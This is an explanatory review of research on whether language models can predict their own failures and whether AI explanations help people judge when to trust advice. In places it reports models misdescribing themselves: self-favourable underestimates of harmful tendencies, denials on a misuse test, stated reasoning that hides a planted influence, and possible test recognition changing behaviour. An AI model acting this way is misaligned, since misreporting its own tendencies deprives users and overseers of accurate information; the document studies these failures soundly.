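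The team tests whether obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash by removing all the others. But even adding an obstacle to the original scene can change the result. With a new obstacle near the start, the car might take a different path and never come close to obstacle 6. Engineers can keep the three obstacles and vary the rest to look for more crashes, which is useful when crashes are rare, but they have to run the simulator each time to find out whether the car crashes.

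A collection of such crashes could suggest a general rule, for example that the car fails when it has to turn sharply twice in quick succession. Several rules would usually fit the same crashes, just as two readings fit the translation neuron. To find out which rule predicts failures, the engineers would have to build scenes for which the rules give different predictions, and record those predictions before letting the car drive.

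## Tests of whether language models can forecast their own errors

One way to test whether a language model can forecast its own errors is to ask it in plain words, which takes neither a simulator nor access to the network's internals. Researchers ask how confident it is in an answer it has just given, how likely it is to succeed at a task it hasn't started, or how it would behave in a situation they describe. A model might do well at one of these and badly at the others. It can check a finished answer by rereading it, but before starting a task, it has to judge how hard the task is and how good it is at such tasks. A tendency such as giving in to pushback only appears across many conversations, none of which the model normally remembers.

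In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "probability that I know". In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses, and took the results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model knows things about itself that an outsider would not. Newer studies of long tasks and general tendencies have had less encouraging results.

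### Right on average

Many studies report how far a model's average confidence lies from its success rate. In this invented example, two models each answer 200 questions:

| | Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 100 | 70 |
| Model A | 50% | 100 | 70 |
| Model B | 95% | 100 | 90 |
| Model B | 85% | 100 | 50 |

Model A has an average confidence of 70 percent and gets 70 percent of its answers right, so it looks perfectly calibrated on average. But it is right equally often at 90 percent confidence and at 50 percent, so its AUC-ROC is 0.5. Model B also gets 70 percent right, but its average confidence is 90 percent. It is badly overconfident, yet its AUC-ROC is 0.74.

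Suppose a user has time to check 100 answers and picks the less confident ones. The user finds 30 of model A's 60 errors, no more than by picking at random, but 50 of model B's 60. With a record of past results, the user can also correct model B's overconfidence by reading "95" as 90 and "85" as 50, but no such correction would make model A's numbers useful for picking out errors.

### Forecasts before and during a task

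*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The models had to forecast without reasoning first, because a reasoning model could have solved the task while thinking about its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

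Longer tasks give a model more chances to notice that something is going wrong. Barkan and his co-authors also gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and asked for a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their forecasts got better at separating those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they failed, and by the later steps their forecasts separated the two groups less well than at the start.

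In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended Kadavath's measure to the "probability that I succeed". They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies, which could not run the tests, estimated its chance of success. Some of these saw only the task and the existing code, while others saw the finished solution.

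| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after seeing the solution | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC-ROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC-ROC after seeing the solution | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC-ROC when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the solution made the ranking slightly worse for all three models. With 100 tasks the uncertainty is large (the 0.62 could be anything from 0.50 to 0.75), so none of these differences is significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing copy more confident and leads it to give less weight to how hard the task is.

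Estimates made partway through the work resembled model A's. Claude's forecasts fell on nearly every task, and slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve. The average fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at the three-quarter mark, compared with a true success rate of 27 percent. Someone who looked only at these averages would have concluded that Claude was becoming more realistic, even though AUC-ROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

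These falling forecasts seem to conflict with the rising confidence of the Sonnet models, but the two experiments used different models, tasks and prompts. Barkan and his co-authors asked the working model itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the work so far and told the evaluator to consider signs of confusion. The prompt may therefore affect confidence as much as the state of the work does.

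Changing how a model states its confidence doesn't necessarily improve its forecasts. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared three ways of collecting confidence from one model on two benchmarks of long tasks. Under all three, early confidence was a weak predictor of the outcome, and confidence became much more informative only near the end. Halfway through the tasks, the model's average confidence was 77 percent, while its success rate was 31 percent. A warning at the end can still stop someone from using a bad result, but it can't prevent wasted effort or damage along the way.

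Asking the models to look for bugs instead of giving a general review reduced their overconfidence. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, which a simple correction for overconfidence could also have achieved. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones, which suggests that they found real problems, although neither result was significant.

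In one case, a task required a library's website to return an extra identifier with its search results. The proposed solution was one line that added the identifier to the list of fields the site fetches. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of working. A reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further and saw that a later function would leave the new field out of the output. That reviewer gave it a 25 percent chance, and the solution failed. Supporters of explanatory models hope for forecasts like the second one, because it came from working out what the code would do. But the reviewer had to be told to look for a fault, and on average reviewers given that instruction ranked attempts only a little better than chance.

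### Learning from failure

Barkan and his co-authors also tested whether models update after failing. They offered each model nine Python tasks in a row as paid contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning a dollar for a correct solution and losing a dollar for a wrong one. It could see the earlier contracts and their results. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average.

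GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and made about zero profit throughout. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had not become better at ranking tasks, but being more selective let it use the ranking ability it already had. For example, a model that accepts half of the contracts and can solve 65 percent of them earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.15 dollars per offer. All the models stayed overconfident, even after failing about half the time. Their decisions made sense given their own forecasts, so better forecasts would have led to better decisions.

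These tasks were either ones that every model in the original comparison could solve or ones that none could. A model could therefore have picked good contracts by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about itself.

Training might do more than a few failures in one conversation. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for accurate confidence at each step of a task. If the model states confidence *c*, and *Y* is 1 when the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 when it fails, the reward is

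1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

With this scoring, a model gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30 percent, a forecast of 30 percent scores 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.43.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts in three text-based environments. The AUC-ROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld (household chores), from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (adventure games) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop (online shopping). The number of steps so far and the length of the model's output explain part of this gain. A formula that used only those two quantities scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara removed the influence of both quantities, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training.

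During further training on live tasks, the model learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That second ability matters more to someone supervising an agent, who already knows the task is hard and needs to decide whether to stop this particular attempt.

### Whether more capable models forecast better

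On the short Python tasks, Barkan and his co-authors found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, but they found no such trend for Llama or GPT. On the repair tasks, models that reason at length forecast their own success no better than the others did. GPT-4o, the weakest model, was the only one that became much less overconfident.

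*Blind Spots* (2026) reports a clearer difference between a large model and two small ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. Before starting, the large model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark. The small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder benchmark, all three lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

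Such gaps shrink when a model gets better at the tasks, even if it has learned nothing about itself. A model that always forecasts 80 percent is 40 points overconfident if it succeeds 40 percent of the time, but only 10 points overconfident if it succeeds 70 percent of the time. Ranking is therefore the better test. The newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the ranking tests above date from around the end of 2025, so current ones may do better, but those tests give little reason to expect that the ability grows with general skill.

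### Self-descriptions that fit other models equally well

A model can forecast its own success accurately just by knowing which tasks are hard for everyone. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge. They used nine tests of behaviour, including tests of bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and factual knowledge. The tests covered twelve model configurations: six small and medium-sized models, and three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each run with and without reasoning.

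In the pushback test, a model answers exam questions correctly and a user then insists on a different answer. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model gave up its correct answer in each school or university subject, and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its predictions gave no information about where it would.

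The main comparison keeps the information the same and changes whom the question is about. These are average correlations across the nine tests:

| Information given | The model about itself | The model about capable AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself never did better than asking about AI in general. The last column has an advantage because averaging several models' answers reduces noise, so comparing single models is fairer. When a model was shown the exact questions, its answers about itself correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Seeing its own past results didn't give a model an advantage either, since its correlation was 0.19, while a different model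 given the same record reached 0.28.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models predict their own behavior using a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants. Models' predictions about themselves are also biased in their own favor. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

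The strength of this null result depends on how much the models' behaviour differed. On the knowledge test, models largely found the same subjects hard, and only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to one model. The figure was about 97 percent on a test in which the model plays an airline's agent and a customer demands something that company policy forbids, so self-knowledge could have helped most there. Models shown the exact opening scored higher when predicting their own behaviour (0.11) than when predicting that of AI in general (−0.09), but the test had only seven conditions per model, too few to support a conclusion either way. Across all tests, answers based on the exact questions added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour, though this could also reflect careful reading of the questions.

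The knowledge test is the closest of the nine to a forecast of errors. Other models' average results on it predicted a model's results at 0.83, far better than the model's own predictions did (0.43), even though the model could see the questions. A developer who wants to know which subjects a model will get wrong can therefore learn more from other models' errors than from asking the model. This method won't reveal errors peculiar to one model, such as those caused by a shortcut in its training data.

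Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims in advance and tested them once on new data. Nine of the thirteen claims held, one held partly and three failed. One failed claim concerned scale. On average, the leading models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than the smaller models', but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a real improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's kind of training, in which a model learns to predict a feature of its next response, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46 to 74 percent, but its predictions of its general tendencies hardly changed (0.18 to 0.19). Training models directly on their measured tendencies worked better, though only for similar questions. It also changed their behaviour, so a model could be partly describing how it behaved before the training. The researchers hypothesise that the activity that produces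 the next response contains traces of it, which training can connect to an answer, while a tendency across many situations isn't stored anywhere in a single run.

### Where a self-prediction can go wrong

A wrong self-prediction doesn't always mean that the model lacks self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar divide the process into eight links and argue that any miss must come from at least one of them. Invented failures in the pushback test illustrate each link:

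| Link | Possible failure | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assumptions | Answering the question changes how the model later behaves | The comparison |
| Wording | The researcher writes "disagrees" but the test user insists | The question |
| Understanding | The model imagines a mild query | The question |
| Access | The model has no information about how often it gives in | Self-knowledge |
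| Reporting | The model has the information but says "never" because giving in sounds bad | The honesty or form of the answer |
| Interpretation | The researcher applies an answer about history questions to law | The researcher's inference |
| Behaviour | The model recognises the test and acts differently | The test |
| Scoring | The sample is too small to measure the rate | The measurement |

Only a failure of access is direct evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. A failure of reporting harms a user who relies on the answer just as much, but a better way of asking might fix it.

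Several controls narrow down the cause. Showing the model the exact questions largely removes problems of wording, understanding and interpretation, at least in the five tests that don't involve long interactions. Blandfort and Pawar also dropped results that were too noisy to score, and found that models gave consistent predictions when asked repeatedly. The main possible causes left are problems with access and reporting.

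To test for withheld knowledge, researchers borrowed a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would show, without identifying any of them, and the researchers compare totals for lists with and without the behaviour being tested. On six smaller models, the resulting predictions had zero correlation with behaviour. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time stopped one model's denials on a test of misuse and raised its correlation to about 0.47, but it didn't work for the others.

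A few models consistently got the pushback test backwards, rating themselves firm in the subjects where they gave in most. Reversing their answers would have given usable information, so access can't have failed completely. Overall, the evidence points to poor access, with some distortion in reporting. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their method can't fully separate the two, because a model that makes up an answer and one that consistently conceals the truth can produce the same text. They also couldn't rule out that models recognised the tests, which were public.

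### Stated reasons as predictions

A model that can't describe its tendencies might still reveal them in the reasons it gives for a particular answer. Researchers call these reasons faithful if they match the process that produced the answer. Suppose a language model rates an asthmatic with pneumonia as low-risk and cites her asthma as the reason. The reason is medically wrong, but if it is faithful, a doctor can infer that the model will treat other asthmatics the same way, and can object. If the model instead cites her age and normal blood pressure, the doctor may agree and never learn that the model treats asthma as a sign of low risk.

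One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to plant an influence on its answer and check whether that influence appears in the reasoning. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. Such a test can prove that stated reasoning leaves something out, but not that it is complete, because the test covers only the influences that the experimenters thought to plant.

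Another test checks whether the reasons a model gives let a reader predict its other answers, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates it with a model that answers yes to "do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right. When the output is a summary or medical advice, readers can't predict the exact words, but a good explanation should still narrow down the possibilities.

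Readers can often guess the new answer without the explanation, so the test needs a comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a reader predict the new answer twice, first from the original question and answer alone, then with the explanation. If the reader is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 81 percent with it, the explanation added almost nothing, although 81 percent alone would look impressive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two steps with both people and language models as readers.

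*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their unusual behaviour and mistakes, where a reader most needs a warning, help predict what the models will do. Two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, explained what they had done. Five other language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict how the Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. They predicted no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone.

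The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate than if they had ignored them. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would have changed the model's behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

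## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge when to trust

An accurate explanation of an AI system protects people from its mistakes only if it leads them to reject the system's wrong advice. In most experiments on this, people get advice from an AI system while making a series of decisions, such as whether a news claim is true or a price is fair. Some see only the advice, others also see an explanation, and the researchers compare their decisions.

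### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help users know when to trust a system. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, the work covered explainable models and interfaces, the psychology of explanation, and evaluation on problems in data analysis and autonomy.

Turek's July 2021 DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 did an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900, in person or by video call.

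Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. The slides give no effect sizes for these findings, and the only evaluation report they cite dates from May 2019, about halfway through the programme. The finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong would support the idea that they show people when not to trust a system, but later experiments have mostly not found the same effect.

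Researchers often measured how well people understood a system by asking them to predict what it would do. In one of the programme's studies, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists looked at chest images that might show a collapsed lung. The system explained each decision with examples from its training data, chosen to teach the user why it had made that decision. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had learned something about the algorithm, but being able to predict its answer is not enough to judge whether that answer is correct.

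Hamid, Dodge and colleagues point out that prediction tests can also mislead by treating a near miss as a complete failure. Suppose a game-playing system rates its best move at 0.90 and another at 0.89. A person who predicts the second move is wrong, but may understand the system very well. Hamid and colleagues used a measure called Loss in Value, which would count this as an error of only 0.01. In a study with 69 participants, this measure helped the researchers find out which people their explanations served well, and when.

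Some of the programme's successes did not depend on users judging individual decisions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helps a person check an image classifier for a planted backdoor. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. A technique from Berkeley had an image classifier itself compare the evidence behind a decision with the evidence it had used in training. This raised its accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds, and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

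Another Berkeley project let users give a self-driving system advice in the form of written rules. Giving advice increased their trust far more than explanations alone did. Turek reports that the advice also made the driving safer, which matters because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the development teams, concluded that explanations have to be highly tailored to the situation where people use them.

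### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In this invented example, doctors choose between two treatments for each of 100 patients, and the system's advice is right for 80 of them:

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 60 | 72 |
| Correct advice overridden | 20 | 8 |
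| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 10 | 6 |
| Right decisions | 70 | 78 |

With explanations, the doctors agree with the system on 86 patients instead of 70 and make eight more right decisions, but they also accept 14 of the system's 20 errors instead of 10. Their accuracy rises because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so agreeing more often helps more patients than it harms. Doctors who accepted all the advice without checking it would have made 80 right decisions.

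Now suppose the system moves to a hospital where it is right for only 40 of 100 patients, and the doctors accept correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before. Without explanations, they make 0.75 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 right decisions. With explanations, they make 0.9 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 54, so the same explanations now do harm when people most need to know that the system is failing.

To detect this, researchers have to report how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they accept wrong advice. Without explanations, the doctors accept 75 percent of correct advice and 50 percent of wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90 percent of correct advice and 70 percent of wrong advice. The gap shrinks from 25 to 20 percentage points, so the doctors become slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

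Some experiments also record each person's own answer before showing the advice. This separates people who changed their minds because of the system from those who would have agreed with it anyway. But it can also affect the result, because committing to an answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people less likely to accept wrong advice but require more effort.

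### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared separate groups of people on how many decisions they got right, where each decision had two possible answers. The explanations showed which features had influenced the system's output, showed similar examples, or described a change to the input that would change the output (counterfactual explanations).

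Haag expresses each effect as a standardised mean difference, the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the standard deviation among participants. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did better than people who had the AI's advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), so nearly all the benefit comes from the advice. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, as in the used-car experiment described below, these effects are about six points and one point.

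Even the one point may be too generous. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after the experiment had begun, and results that the researchers might have selected. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the effect of explanations grew with the risk:

| Risk of bias | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
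| High | 0.28 |

The effect differed significantly between the risk-of-bias groups, but it was not significant in the low-risk studies. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias. Without them, the average effect fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero. The comparison with no support did not show this pattern, so the studies with a higher risk of bias did not exaggerate every effect.

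Explanations seem to have made little difference in most of the experiments, although an average near zero could also result from large benefits in some studies and large harms in others. When Haag removed five outlying results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average was still only 0.10. This isn't conclusive, because removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more alike. Haag thinks the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, and cites experiments that found clear benefits and others that found harm.

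The meta-analysis also measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice. The small gain could have come from people agreeing with the system more often, as the doctors did.

### Used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people from Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars but weren't professional dealers or appraisers. Each participant saw 16 real listings, with photographs and specifications, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already determined the right answers. Advice came from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers selected listings so that it was right 75 percent of the time.

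All participants saw the system's overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one that GPT-5.1 had based on the photographs and one based on the specifications. Half of the participants in each of these groups also got written explanations. The four resulting groups had 60 people each:

| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
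| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Across both kinds of display, explanations significantly raised the acceptance of correct advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, not a significant difference. They also made more correct decisions with explanations, as the researchers had predicted.

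There is only weak evidence that this apparent improvement came without making people worse at overriding wrong advice. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from a 31 percent fall in the odds of overriding wrong advice to a 20 percent rise. Mishra and colleagues also did not find that explanations affected the acceptance of correct and wrong advice differently. They conclude that neither the explanations nor the separate verdicts helped people tell good advice from bad.

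Participants would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted all the advice, which is better than any of the four groups did. Mishra and colleagues borrow the term "blind-adherence paradox" for results like this, in which people do better by following a system more, although they are no better at spotting its errors. Participants who saw the fullest display accepted correct advice 9.6 points more often than those who saw the plainest, and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. If these differences held elsewhere, the fullest display would improve decisions only when the system was right more than about 47 percent of the time (8.4 / (9.6 + 8.4)).

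Mishra and colleagues had hoped that showing separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications would make people suspicious when the two disagreed. Showing disagreement had no effect, but showing agreement made people more trusting. They accepted 80.0 percent of correct advice instead of 70.8 percent, but overrode only 25.0 percent of wrong advice instead of 37.5 percent. The agreement should not have reassured them, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the system was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share the same mistake.

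In other systems, disagreement may well be a sign of error, and people who learn how a system performs might learn to use it as a warning, but the participants here never found out whether their decisions were right. Still, the results show that information about a system's inner workings can make its advice more persuasive without giving people a way to check it.

Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research with similar results. In one experiment, showing people how a model had reached its prediction made them less likely to notice large errors. In another, explanations with no useful content increased trust. A review of 106 experiments found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone.

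### When explanations helped

Explanations have done better when they made the advice easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. An AI system suggested the answer to each maze, and in some conditions it also explained its suggestion. Following a drawn route through a hard maze takes much less effort than solving it, and a route that crosses a wall is wrong. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation saved them work in this way, but not when checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze.

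This could be why DARPA's teams found that explanations improve performance only when the task is difficult. It may also be why the used-car explanations had so little effect, since a buyer who reads that the mileage justifies the price still doesn't know what such a car should cost.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on false information from language models, including the maze study. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so researchers often can't tell why an intervention worked.

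In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people used a language model's responses to answer factual questions. They relied less on wrong responses that cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations by themselves could make people rely more on both right and wrong responses, and led them to ask fewer follow-up questions. A likely reason is that people can check an answer against its sources but may take an explained answer to be complete.

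But people don't necessarily use the sources they get. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that people in an earlier question-answering experiment opened at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. They suspect the benefit came more from the credibility of the sources, which the experimenters had vetted, than from what people read in them.

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues therefore included the evidence in the task and left out the names of the sources. A language model judged whether eight claims were true and reported how certain it was, and 208 crowdworkers decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.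 A control group saw neither explanation.

In every condition, participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Those who had explanations used the documents less, but returned to them when an explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. This is roughly what a designer would want, provided people can recognise a flawed explanation. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. The people who most needed to check may therefore have been the least likely to, but the correlation can't show whether trust led them to skip the documents.

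In preliminary tests, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. People with enough time and good evidence may not need the system's explanation.

Explanations can also help by pointing to specific evidence. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 such decisions. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often.

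This result is weaker evidence than the maze study because the AI systems wrote their own explanations. The explanations that cited clues could have differed in other ways, such as coming from better systems. Gor and colleagues also found that players trusted explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question, while coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. A system could also learn to quote clues in support of wrong answers.

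The tournament also confirmed that agreement sways people. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI teammate gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion from another AI 64.5 percent of the time. When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance.

Players were better at judging an AI by its record. Before a different type of question, they could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. They knew how it had done so far, but had to decide without seeing its answer or any explanation. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and captured 79 percent of what a team with perfect foresight could have gained.

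Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, reading descriptions of the kinds of case a system tends to get wrong helped people in three domains detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. A general warning is much less useful. Medical students who read that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who had no warning. The warning applied equally to every answer, so it gave them no reason to doubt one more than another.

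### Whether researchers tested the right explanations

These results may mean that explanations can't calibrate people's trust, because people take an explanation as a sign of competence and agree more, whatever its content. Supporters of explanatory models can reply that most of the tested explanations didn't describe causes or limits, which is largely correct. Showing which features influenced an output doesn't show whether they cause the outcome. In the used-car experiment, the explanations gave only reasons in favor of the system's verdict, so they could hardly help people notice when it was wrong.

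In Haag's meta-analysis, counterfactual explanations, which may seem closer to what supporters want, had an effect of −0.02 compared with AI advice alone (confidence interval −0.26 to 0.21). This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm, and the effect did not differ significantly from that of other types of explanation.

These counterfactuals also describe how the system behaves, not how the world works. An example for the pneumonia model might be "if this patient did not have asthma, the model would give her a higher risk of death". A doctor might find this strange enough to investigate, but someone without medical training could just as easily conclude that asthma is good for pneumonia patients.

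None of these experiments gave people a causal explanation of the domain that included the conditions under which the advice holds, so the results neither support nor refute the claim that such explanations would help. They do count against the broader hope that almost any information about a system's reasoning will show users when to distrust it.

The successful interventions suggest that it may be easier to communicate where a system fails than why. But descriptions of where a system fails usually come from errors somebody has already seen, so they couldn't have alerted doctors at hospital B to the problem with a new way of assigning care. A causal explanation could have, by showing doctors that the model's estimates for asthmatics hold only if those patients get intensive care.

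A direct test could give one group of doctors that causal explanation and another group only the instruction "do not use for patients who will be treated at home". Both groups would judge patients for whom the assumption holds and patients for whom it doesn't. If they rejected wrong advice equally often, the instruction alone would be enough for these patients. The explanation might still help in cases the instruction doesn't cover, such as a patient whom the hospital admits but can't place in intensive care because no bed is free. A third group should get a plausible but false causal explanation, since a convincing causal story might make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice than a list of features does.

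The results would also depend on who takes part. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Unlike the doctors who explained the asthma rule, most participants in these experiments were not professionals in the field they were judging, and they often had only minutes for each decision.
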